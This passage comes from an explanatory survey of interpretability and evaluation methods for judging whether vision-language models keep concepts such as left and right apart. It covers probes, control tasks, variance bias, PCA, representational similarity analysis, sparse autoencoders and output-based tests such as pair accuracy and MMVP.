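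Averaging across patches can also erase a difference in position, as in the two-patch example. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids some of this loss. Each object in its synthetic images covers a block of 4 × 4 visual tokens, and the concept vector for "red" or "square" has a separate direction for each of the 16 positions in the block. The score for a concept is the average of 16 dot products. The paper also computes scores for colours and shapes absent from the image, to show how high a score gets without the concept.

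### Linear probes and control tasks

A cosine between averages ignores how much individual inputs scatter. A linear probe takes the individual activations, each with a label, and learns a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for the left photographs and low for the right ones. The researcher then measures its accuracy on photographs it did not train on. For the mugs, a good probe ignores the first entry and checks whether the second is above zero. Each average lies five standard deviations from that boundary, so the probe misclassifies about three photographs in ten million. If the scatter were 5 instead of 0.1, both averages and every cosine between them would stay the same, but the best probe would be right only 54% of the time.

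The usual worry about probes is that they find too much. A flexible classifier with enough examples can learn labels that have little to do with how the model organises its activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also invented a control task with the same 45 outputs, in which every word in the vocabulary has one random tag that it keeps in all contexts. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe has to memorise the tag of each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

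selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

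The choice of measure can also change which layer seems to represent a distinction better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) discusses a weakness in the method that this explanation points to. Control tasks rely on the assumption that the activations do not contain the random labels, so any success comes from the probe alone. But the labels depend on the word, and the activations contain the word. The paper's own method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task and so appeared unselective, although another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. A high control score may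 therefore mean either that the probe memorises well or that word identity is easy to read from the activations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the standard check in 2026, and researchers now often design the control around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,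 so they pick up something besides position. For the mug photographs, a comparable control would give each pair of objects its own random label regardless of their arrangement, so that a probe could learn the labels only by recognising the objects.

Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a weaker check. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count is odd or even scored at least 99.97%, while control probes with shuffled labels scored 50%. That rules out some errors in the procedure. But labels shuffled this way have no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a probe that could memorise a great deal would score at chance on new examples.

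Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, gave eight vision-language models questions about the colour, material, number, shape and size of simple objects in computer-generated scenes. They trained probes with 512 hidden units to read the answers from the models' activations, and trained control probes on shuffled labels. They extracted the activations with the paper's new toolkit, VLM-Lens, which works on any layer. Probes on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect on many kinds of question, particularly at the last layer. Probes on LLaVA-1.5 did only slightly better than the controls, which Sheta and colleagues take as a sign of weaker competence. However, they averaged the activations over all the tokens before probing, so the poor results could also mean that LLaVA-1.5 keeps the relevant differences at particular tokens and averaging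 diluted them.

### How much variance a distinction takes up

A probe measures how well the activation predicts the concept. Many other methods measure, at least implicitly, how much of the variation in the activations the concept accounts for. These two quantities can be very different.

For example, suppose we add photographs with a bowl in place of the mug, with averages (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The overall mean becomes (5, 0). The object shifts the first entry by 5 in either direction, a variance of 25. The left or right position shifts the second entry by 0.5 in either direction, a variance of 0.25. Ignoring the scatter, the object accounts for 99% of the total variance and the position for 1%, but a probe can still read the position almost perfectly.

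Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found such imbalances in trained networks. They trained a small four-layer network to answer two questions about strings of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one specific digit was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The other 27 digits were noise. Both answers mattered equally in the task, and the network computed both from its second-to-last layer with the same kind of linear step. By the end of training, it answered both questions perfectly on new strings.

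They then predicted the activations of that layer from the value of one feature f at a time. If φ is the activation after subtracting the mean, and Wf is the best linear prediction of it from the feature, the share of variance that the feature explains is

R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ − Wf‖²) / (average of ‖φ‖²)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. Most single neurons respond to the easy feature, and even among those that carry information about the hard one, the easy feature usually explains more of their activity.

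The 5%, though a weak signal, determines the network's answer about the hard feature rather than being a by-product. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by taking the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then adding or subtracting multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test string. It didn't change the answers about the other feature, except when the change to the hard feature was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature also took a much smaller change than flipping the answer about the other one.

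The imbalance comes partly from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance it takes up keeps growing long afterwards, particularly while the network is learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first only narrowed the gap. The imbalance also arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate patterns, so the variance spreads over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern among its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Frequency matters too. Features present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the network answered perfectly about both.

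The direction of the bias varies. With dropout and some optimisers, including the widely used Adam, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature. In image classifiers that had to report an object's colour, texture and shape, colour took up the most variance in plain convolutional networks, while shape took up the most in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. Both kinds of network had learned colour first. In the experiment closest to the mug photographs, a network was shown pictures of three objects and had to report the properties of one, and whether the other two had the same properties as each other. These relations took up less variance than the simple properties at the last pooling layer, though the gap had almost disappeared one stage later. "Left of" is also a relation, so it might also take up little variance in a vision-language model, but these were small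 networks trained on artificial images.

One can object to calling this a bias, since the network does compute the features differently. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection, but reply that they are concerned with bias in the conclusions researchers draw. They also doubt that a better metric alone would solve the problem. A metric that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal, as would whitening, and in a network with two yes/no outputs, only two directions of the final activations can affect the answers.

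Their most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate state is deliberately hard to read, yet the computation is systematic and the decrypted result is correct. It is usually too slow to be practical, which may be one reason networks tend to have more readable representations.

### Principal components and the colour-word study

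Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a common way of simplifying activations before comparing them. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A researcher keeps the first few directions and discards the rest.

In the mug and bowl example, the first component is the object and the second is the position. If we keep only the first component, both mug averages become 5 after centring, so their cosine is 1 and no probe can separate them. Keeping both gives a cosine of 0.98, and a probe separates them easily. Lampinen and colleagues found the same effect in their network. When they kept two components, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature, but it stayed at chance for the hard one until they kept at least four. A plot of the first two components would show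 two clusters but not the hard feature.

Sheta and colleagues studied how the number of components affects comparisons in a real vision-language model. They adapted the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" when the ink is blue. Each image showed a colour word in a second colour on a background of a third, for example "white" in yellow letters on blue. They gave LLaVA-1.5 each image with the ambiguous request to describe its colour in one word. For reference, they also ran the model on ten web-search images of each basic colour.

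They applied PCA to the centred activations of the reference images, projected the colour-word images onto the leading components, and computed their cosine similarity to each reference colour. If the activations encode the background, for example, an image with a blue background should be more similar to the blue references than to the others. They computed this difference in similarity between matching and non-matching colours for the word, the font and the background, at different layers and with different numbers of components.

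All three gaps were clear, but only when enough components were kept. The background produced the largest gap, as one might expect from its area, followed by the written word and then the colour of its letters. So the same image is similar to three colours at once, and how similar depends on the layer and the number of components. A study that kept only the first few components could have reported that LLaVA-1.5 barely distinguishes colours in these images.

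Sheta and colleagues conclude that colour does not lie along a single direction. They may be right, since colours vary in more than one way, but the need for several components doesn't establish it. In the mug and bowl example, position lies along exactly one direction but appears only with the second component, because PCA orders directions by how much the reference images vary along them. The same could happen with colour, since web images for "red" and "blue" differ in much besides colour.

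### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares two models by the distances between activations within each one. A researcher runs the same n inputs through both models, computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each model, and correlates the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances. This works even when the models have different numbers of neurons, so that their activations cannot be compared entry by entry. The list from one model is enough to show which concepts lie close together in that model.

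Including the averages for mugs and bowls, there are four inputs and six distances between them. The table compares the full example with two simpler systems, one that keeps only the first entry and one that keeps only the second.

| Pair | Both entries | Object only | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug left, mug right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| mug left, bowl left | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| mug left, bowl right | 10.05 | 10 | 1 |
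| mug right, bowl left | 10.05 | 10 | 1 |
| mug right, bowl right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| bowl left, bowl right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first column of distances comes from a system that can tell left from right, the second from one that cannot, and the third from one that can only tell left from right. The correlation between the first and second columns is above 0.9999, while between the first and third it is about −0.5. By this measure, the first system is nearly identical to the second and quite unlike the third.

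Trained networks gave similarly misleading results. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network that computes both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that compute only the easy one, and very different from networks that compute only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar even to one another. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks appeared less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. Using cosine distance instead of ordinary distance gave similar results.

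Two systems can therefore have a high similarity score even when one makes a distinction that the other lacks. A researcher interested in left and right can reduce this problem by choosing inputs that vary in little else, such as photographs of mugs alone, but has to know beforehand which distinction to look for.

### Shared neurons

Another approach is to list the neurons that respond to each concept, then divide the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If a neuron counts as responding when its activation is above 1, both mug concepts activate the first neuron and neither activates the second. The overlap is one out of one, or 100%, even though the second neuron's activations, all below the threshold, separate the concepts perfectly.

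Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, studied shared neurons in CLIP's image encoder. They were interested in binding, which means attaching each property to the right object, as in telling a red square and a green circle from a green square and a red circle. They made 500 pictures of simple shapes, using five shapes, six colours and five positions, and recorded 24,576 neurons. For each neuron they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 features occurred in them. Dividing each count by the total gives the neuron's affinities a₁ to a₁₆, and the entropy

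−Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

shows how selective the neuron is. It is 0 if only one feature ever occurs, 0.69 if two occur equally often, and 2.77 if all 16 do. One of the selective neurons, number 563 in the 16th layer, responded strongly to circles and also to squares, and its activation stayed low on a picture that contained only a triangle.

This neuron alone can't show whether CLIP treats circles and squares as the same shape, because the model has thousands of others. A common explanation for neurons like this one is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if circle is (1, 0), square is (−0.5, 0.87) and triangle is (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair shares at least one neuron with a non-zero value, yet the three directions are 120 degrees apart and easy to distinguish.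 If their activations add up, however, a picture with all three shapes gives (0, 0), the same as an empty picture. Shared neurons can therefore cause confusion in crowded scenes even when the model separates the concepts well one at a time.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested whether this overlap makes features harder to tell apart. For every pair of features, they added both affinities over the 1,000 most selective neurons and called the sum superposition. Pairs with higher sums had average embeddings that were closer together, and more images whose nearest average belonged to the wrong feature. They describe the correlation as weak and in need of further study.

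The measure is also questionable because two concepts can score high without sharing any neurons. Each neuron's affinities add up to 1, so a neuron that responds only to circles adds 1 to the score for circle and square, as does a neuron that responds equally to both. Adding up the smaller of the two affinities would avoid this, because the first neuron would add 0 and the second 0.5.

Different neurons can also overlap in meaning. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the images, or parts of images, that activate each neuron most. They run these through a separate model such as CLIP, average the resulting vectors for each neuron, and compare neurons by the cosine between their averages. This works even for neurons from different models, but it measures how similarly the separate model represents the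 images, not what the neurons do.

Dreyer and colleagues warn that neurons with similar average vectors can have very different functions. For example, two neurons might both respond to stripes, one on zebras and the other on striped boarfish. In a model that has to tell these animals apart, the first could be evidence for the zebra and the second for the fish, so merging the neurons because they "mean the same" would damage that distinction.

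In another example from the paper, an image classifier had learned a mop-like feature that it used to recognise both mops and Komondors, dogs with white, mop-like coats. A more extensively trained version had a separate feature for the dog. Even in the first classifier, "Komondor" and "mop" were different outputs, so other features could still help distinguish them.

### Sparse autoencoder features

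If single neurons mix concepts, one response is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation v from a few active features out of a long list. It computes the feature activations φ and the reconstruction v̂ as

φ = σ(W_enc(v − b))

v̂ = W_dec φ + b

where σ sets negative values to zero in the simplest version, and b is a learned constant that can absorb the shared part of the activations. Training minimises

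‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ φᵢ

The autoencoder's training loss has one term that penalises reconstruction errors and another that penalises feature activity, so training favours using few features. Researchers measure the overlap between two concepts by comparing the features that each one activates.

For the mugs and bowls, suppose b is (5, 0) and there are four features of length 1: mug, bowl, left and right. The average for a mug on the left activates "mug" at about 5 and "left" at about 0.5, and the average for a mug on the right activates "mug" and "right". The two concepts share one of the three active features. Comparing features is more informative than a single cosine because it also shows which features the concepts share and which they don't.

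However, the sparsity penalty can remove the component that distinguishes two concepts. A feature that should rebuild a component of size d adds (d − φ)² + λφ to the loss. This is lowest at φ = d − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, "mug" falls from 5 to 4.5 and "left" falls from 0.5 to 0. Mugs on the left and right now activate exactly the same feature, so the description loses a distinction that is still in the model. Lampinen and colleagues raise the general concern that, because the training objective rewards rebuilding features with high variance, a sparse autoencoder may neglect others that matter just as much to the model's computations.

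There is also the question of whether each feature stands for one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a monosemanticity score to test this for image features. The calculation for one feature has four steps:

1. Run a large set of images through a separate encoder, DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity s for every pair of images.
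2. Record how strongly each image activates the feature, and rescale these values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Give each pair of images a weight r, the product of their two rescaled activations.
4. Average the similarities over all pairs, using these weights.

The score is close to 1 if the images that activate the feature all look alike to DINOv2. The formula as printed divides the weighted sum by the number of pairs, which would give almost zero for any feature that responds to few images. The reported scores make sense only if one divides by the total weight:

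score = Σ r s / Σ r

In CLIP's image encoder, the best original neuron scored 0.01 at every layer tested. The best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many features as the layer has neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Best scores don't show how typical features perform, and they tend to rise when there are more features to choose from, so a comparison across all features is more informative. With as many features as neurons, about 90% of the autoencoder's features scored better than the original neurons. Widening the autoencoder raised scores overall up to four times the original width, then lowered them.

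The score also agrees fairly well with human judgement. In 1,000 questions, people saw the top images for two neurons and chose the more uniform set. The majority choice matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two neurons' scores were nearly equal and 93.5% when they were far apart.

However, a high score can mislead when two concepts are closely related. If DINOv2 gives nearly the same vector to photographs with the mug to the left of the plate and to the right of it, a feature that responds to both will count as monosemantic. Its score would show that it represents mugs beside plates, but would show almost nothing about whether it distinguishes left from right.

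A researcher would also have to check what the autoencoder leaves out. The autoencoder in the paper reconstructed 66.8% of the variance when limited to 20 active features per image. Raising the limit to 50 increased this to 74.9% but made the features less monosemantic. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network accounted for about 5% of the variance, so the third of the variance missing at the 20-feature limit could contain several distinctions of that size.

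## How do tests of the outputs show that a model keeps two concepts apart?

A behavioural distinction is a systematic difference in a model's outputs that tracks the difference between two concepts. Testing for one avoids some of the problems with cosines, because the outputs don't depend on how researchers centre or scale the activations. Picozzi (2026) found in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that several kinds of language model were more alike in the distances between their next-word probabilities than in the distances between their activations.

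However, the results depend on the question. A model could describe both mug photographs in the same words and still answer correctly when asked which side the mug is on.

### Free description

The most open-ended test is to ask the model to describe each image and check whether the descriptions make the distinction. If they include "left" for the photographs with the mug on the left and "right" for the others, the evidence is strong, because the prompt contained neither word.

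If it mentions neither, we learn very little. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that people tend to leave spatial words out of captions unless told to use them, particularly when the objects are similar in size and easy to move. Models learn from such captions. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, searched LLaVA-1.5's training data for six phrases such as "on the left" and "to the right". At least one appeared in 12,957 of about 665,000 conversations (2%) and in 560 of about 558,000 captions (0.1%). We should therefore expect a caption like "A mug and a plate on a table" for both photographs, even from a model that can tell them apart.

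Descriptions are also hard to score, because human judges are expensive and, as Li and colleagues point out, a language model used as a judge can make mistakes.

### Forced choice and matching

A forced-choice question lists the permitted answers: "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the plate? Answer left or right." The model can't leave the distinction out, as it can in a description, so a wrong answer is more informative than an omission. But the model also has to answer when it can't tell which answer is correct, so some correct answers will be lucky guesses, and a preference for one word can be mistaken for knowledge of the distinction.

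A researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives to candidate answers instead of reading its reply. Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) did this with pictures that have two interpretations in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, and separately asked the models for free descriptions. The probabilities depend partly on the wording of the labels. For one picture, replacing "beggar" with the less familiar "panhandler" sharply shifted the probabilities towards the other label, a face.

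Image-text matching uses one candidate caption at a time. The score that Li and colleagues use is

P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[caption]'? Please answer yes or no.")

Researchers compute a score for each caption and count the caption with the higher score as the model's choice. CLIP's cosine similarity also gives one number for each image and caption, so they can compare CLIP directly with models that produce text.

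Forced choice and matching can give very different results. On photographs with one object in front of or behind another, LLaVA-1.5 got both pictures of a pair right 53% of the time with "Yes" probabilities and 97% with a direct question. LLaMA-3-V-8B, which uses the same image encoder, showed the opposite pattern on left and right, scoring 100% with "Yes" probabilities and 46% with a direct question. Either model would look weak on the less favourable test alone.

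A similarity judgement, such as a rating from 1 to 10 for how alike two pictures are, is harder to interpret. The mug photographs are very alike, so a rating of 9 doesn't mean the model has missed the difference. The rating becomes useful when compared with a baseline. If two copies of the same photograph get 10 and the left/right pair reliably gets 9, something about the change has affected the output, though it might be the shadow rather than the switch between left and right.

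Asking whether two pictures are the same is ambiguous, because "the same" could refer to the objects or to their arrangement. "Is the mug on the same side of the plate in both pictures?" is clearer. The test also needs pairs for which the answer is "yes", since otherwise a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. A model may identify the mug's position correctly in each picture but compare the two wrongly, so it helps to ask about each picture separately too.

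### Scoring pictures in pairs

Individual accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model gives the right answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which it gets both pictures right. If b is the share of pairs with both answers right and s the share with exactly one right, then

individual accuracy = b + s/2

pair accuracy = b

A model that always answers "left" gets exactly one picture right in every pair, so it scores 50% on individual pictures and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses independently for each picture also scores 50% individually, but gets both right in 25% of pairs. Pair accuracy below 25% therefore usually means the model is giving the same answer to both pictures. On one left/right set, CLIP scored 49.0% individually and 1.9% on pairs, so it chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs.

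Both accuracies can miss a distinction that the model makes. A model that swapped the meanings of the two words would score 0% on both, even though its answers tracked the mug's position perfectly. To catch this, a researcher should also report how often both answers are wrong.

A failure on a pair can also hide a real difference in the scores. Here are some invented "Yes" probabilities for the mug:

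| Photograph | Caption: "left of" | Caption: "right of" |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the left | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Mug on the right | 0.78 | 0.74 |

A model can fail one test and pass another with the same four scores. When it has to choose the better caption for each photograph, it chooses "left of" both times and fails the pair. When it has to choose the better photograph for each caption, it gets both right, because each caption scores higher with its own photograph (0.80 against 0.78, and 0.74 against 0.70). Li and colleagues use the first test for most of their paired images. For MMVP, a set of 150 pairs of similar images, they follow the original scoring, which requires the model to match both captions correctly.

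The model in the example errs because it generally prefers the "left of" caption. Calibration estimates this preference and subtracts it. The "left of" caption scores 0.10 higher on the first photograph and 0.04 higher on the second, an average of 0.07. Subtracting the average leaves +0.03 and −0.03, which gives the right answer both times. However, two different numbers always fall on opposite sides of their average, so after this correction a model with random scores would get both right half the time instead of a quarter. Estimating the preference from other photographs is safer.

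### Comparing whole output distributions

Accuracy records only which answer came out on top. The Hellinger distance compares all the probabilities. For two distributions p and q it is

d(p, q) = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no answer is possible under both. As *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) explains, taking square roots first means that ordinary straight-line geometry then applies to the distributions.

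Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "left" and 0.1 to "right" for one photograph, and the reverse for the other. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are about 0.949 and 0.316, so the square roots for each word differ by 0.632 and the Hellinger distance is 0.63. For a second model with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, also reversed between the photographs, the distance is only 0.014. Both models get full marks on a test that always takes the more probable word, because their top answer changes between the photographs.

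The difference matters if the model samples words according to their probabilities. The first model would then get both photographs right 0.9² = 81% of the time, and the second 0.51² = 26%, barely better than guessing. If a model returns only text, a researcher has to estimate the probabilities from repeated trials. A few dozen trials would be enough for the first model. The second would require about 5,000 per photograph for the difference between 0.51 and 0.49 to reach two standard errors.

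The list of answers also affects the result. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a study of how language models represent weekdays, keeps the probabilities of the seven day names and puts everything else into an "other" class. If "left" and "right" together received only 1% of the probability, divided 9 to 1 for one photograph and 1 to 9 for the other, the distance with an "other" class would be 0.063. Rescaling the two words' probabilities to add up to 1 would bring it back to 0.63. Both distances are useful, the first for measuring how much the model's likely output changes and the second for measuring how much its preference between the two words changes.

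Almost any change to a picture will shift the model's output probabilities a little, so a small distance between them is not enough to show a behavioural distinction. The distance between the outputs for a photograph with the mug on the left and one with the mug on the right should be larger than the distance for two photographs with the mug on the same side. The shift should also go in the correct direction across many pairs.

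### Wording, order and guessing without the picture

Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy depended on the instruction after the question. For "on" and "under", both "Answer on or under" and "Answer with under or on" gave quite low accuracy, so they used "Choose from the two options" instead. For the other two models, they tried several prompts and kept the best. Choosing the best prompt is reasonable when the aim is to show that a model can make a distinction at all. With about a hundred pairs, a model that was guessing would rarely get above 40% on any one prompt, so picking the best of a few cannot explain scores in the nineties. But accuracy with the best prompt is a poor guide to how the model will do with a user's own wording.

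Consistency across rewordings is also not enough to show that a model keeps two concepts apart, since a model that always answers "left" would be perfectly consistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tested language models on survey questions and found that eight of nine gave the same answer to reworded versions 100% of the time, compared with about 85% for people.

Swapping the order of the answer options separates a preference for a word from a preference for a position. In the same benchmark, reversing the options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share choosing one category by 4.4 percentage points among people and by 10.6 points for a Mistral model. The share barely changed for three other models.

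Swapping the order of the options needs care when a model must answer correctly for both photographs in a pair to score. A model that always picks the first option scores 0% if the order is the same for both photographs, because it gives the same answer twice. If the order is random for each photograph, it scores 25%. If the question offers "left or right" for the mug on the left and "right or left" for the mug on the right, it scores 100% without using the pictures. Testing both orders on both photographs, and requiring all four answers to be right, prevents this.

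Removing the picture shows how much a model can get right from language alone. Cups are usually on tables, not under them, so a model could do well on ordinary photographs without using the picture. The What'sUp photographs avoid this by showing every arrangement for each pair of objects. If a dataset isn't balanced in this way, the baseline is the model's accuracy with a blank picture. When Panagopoulou and colleagues tinted their ambiguous pictures until only one colour was left, most models' preferences between the two labels stayed similar, so those preferences can't have come from anything visible in the picture.

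Another approach keeps the picture but makes the obvious guess wrong. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) does this with photographs of rare but real scenes. For example, a model that relies on what swans are usually like will answer "white" when asked the colour of a black swan.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined rewording with repetition. The benchmark has 544 text and image questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

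The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated runs and closely related variants, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they could do these tasks, but not every time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

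These figures probably overstate how often the best models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Even so, current models can evidently make a distinction in one version of a picture and miss it in another.

The appropriate measure depends on the number of possible answers. A model that guesses between "left" and "right" gets at least one of four tries right 94% of the time and all four right only 6% of the time, so the lenient measure, which requires only one correct answer, is useless here. For open questions, such as counting mugs, even one correct answer is harder to get by luck.

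### Lions without manes

A model's prior knowledge about a category can hide a distinction that the model makes. For *VISaGE*, Frank and Allaway (2025) collected 1,601 photographs of exceptions to general truths, such as a lioness for "lions have manes" or a three-legged cat for "cats have four legs", and the same number of photographs of typical cases. They asked eleven small open models about the individual ("Does this lion have a mane?") and about the category ("Do lions have manes?"), and recorded the first word of each answer.

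The right answer to a question about the individual is "yes" for the typical photograph and "no" for the exception. Seven models were less accurate on the exceptions and four were more accurate. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, dropped from 91% on the typical photographs to 53% on the exceptions, so it apparently could hardly detect whether the mane was there.

The results look different if we count "yes" answers instead of correct ones. The table does this for three of the models, assuming that every wrong answer was a "yes" where "no" was correct, or the reverse.

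| Model | "This lion", typical | "This lion", exception | "Lions", typical | "Lions", exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 91% | 47% | 93% | 68% |
| Molmo | 72% | 16% | 79% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 29% | 87% | 36% |

LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" about twice as often for typical photographs as for exceptions, so its answers tracked the difference. Molmo was more accurate than Gemma 3 12B on exceptions, but the difference in "yes" rates between typical photographs and exceptions was almost the same for both, at 56 percentage points for Molmo and 54 for Gemma. The two models seem to differ mainly in how readily they answer "yes".

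Suppose, for example, that a model is asked whether the lion in an image has a mane. Its knowledge about lions adds 3 to the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no", a visible mane adds 2, and a missing mane subtracts 2. For a male lion the gap is 5 and the probability of "yes" is 0.99, while for a lioness the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The top answer is "yes" both times, although the Hellinger distance between the two output distributions is 0.32. Without the 3 points from prior knowledge, the gaps would be 2 and −2, and the model would answer both correctly.

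Frank and Allaway attribute the drop to knowledge that the category name activates. A general tendency to answer "yes" would also produce it, and questions about features the category normally lacks would help separate the two explanations. For the four models that did better on exceptions, they suggest that asking about a mane at all may imply that this lion is unusual. A tendency to answer "no" would be a simpler explanation. Using the exception's own name ("Does this lioness have a mane?") helped only a little, perhaps because "lioness" and "tripod cat" still contain the category name.

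The photograph had a larger effect on the questions where it should have had none. Lions generally have manes whatever the picture shows, yet all eleven models did 26 to 51 points worse on the category question when the photograph showed an exception, such as a lion without a mane. These wrong answers are evidence that the models registered the missing mane. Gemma 3 12B failed to separate the question about lions in general from the question about the lion in the photograph. Its "yes" rates for the two were within 7 points of each other for both kinds of photograph.

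## How can a model tell apart inputs whose internal states look almost identical?

Some pairs of pictures look obviously different to people but get nearly the same vector from CLIP's image encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) named these CLIP-blind pairs and searched two large image collections for them. They ran the images through CLIP and through DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

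The MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) benchmark has 150 pairs of images and 300 questions. The questions are simple and ask about a detail that differs within each pair, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the vision-language models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini got more pairs right than the 25% expected from guessing.

Tong and colleagues inferred that CLIP's encoder probably represents at least one picture in each pair ambiguously, and that this could limit the models built on it. To support this, they sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. The kinds that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5, with a correlation above 0.7. Larger CLIP models with more training data improved on only two of the nine kinds.

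The evidence that the encoder loses the difference is weaker than it looks, although such a loss would explain all of these results. The correlation is based on nine data points, and it could also arise if the captions used to train both models rarely mention which way a dog is facing. The selection rule requires only a high cosine similarity, which vectors such as (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) can have while still being easy to tell apart.

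### The same encoder with a different readout

Li and colleagues tested the inference by comparing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which contains the same frozen encoder. *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* and *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, both cited earlier, are versions of one paper, first posted in November 2024. The table gives the earlier version's results on the two sets of What'sUp photographs. LLaVA-1.5 answered a direct question, while CLIP chose between two captions.

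| Photographs | Average cosine in CLIP | CLIP, both right | LLaVA-1.5, both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, set A | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| On/under, set A | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% |
| Left/right, set B | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% |
| Front/behind, set B | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% |

The abstract of that version gives an average cosine similarity above 0.99 for left/right pairs. This is true of set A but not set B, although set B's average is still above the MMVP threshold.

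On single photographs from the left/right pairs in set A, CLIP was right 49.0% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 99.0%. The later version scores LLaVA-1.5 by its probability of answering "Yes" to each caption, which is closer to CLIP's test. LLaVA-1.5 still gets 96.6% of single photographs and 93.2% of pairs right, so scoring explains very little of the gap. The encoder's output must contain the difference between left and right in some form, because LLaVA-1.5 has no other access to the picture.

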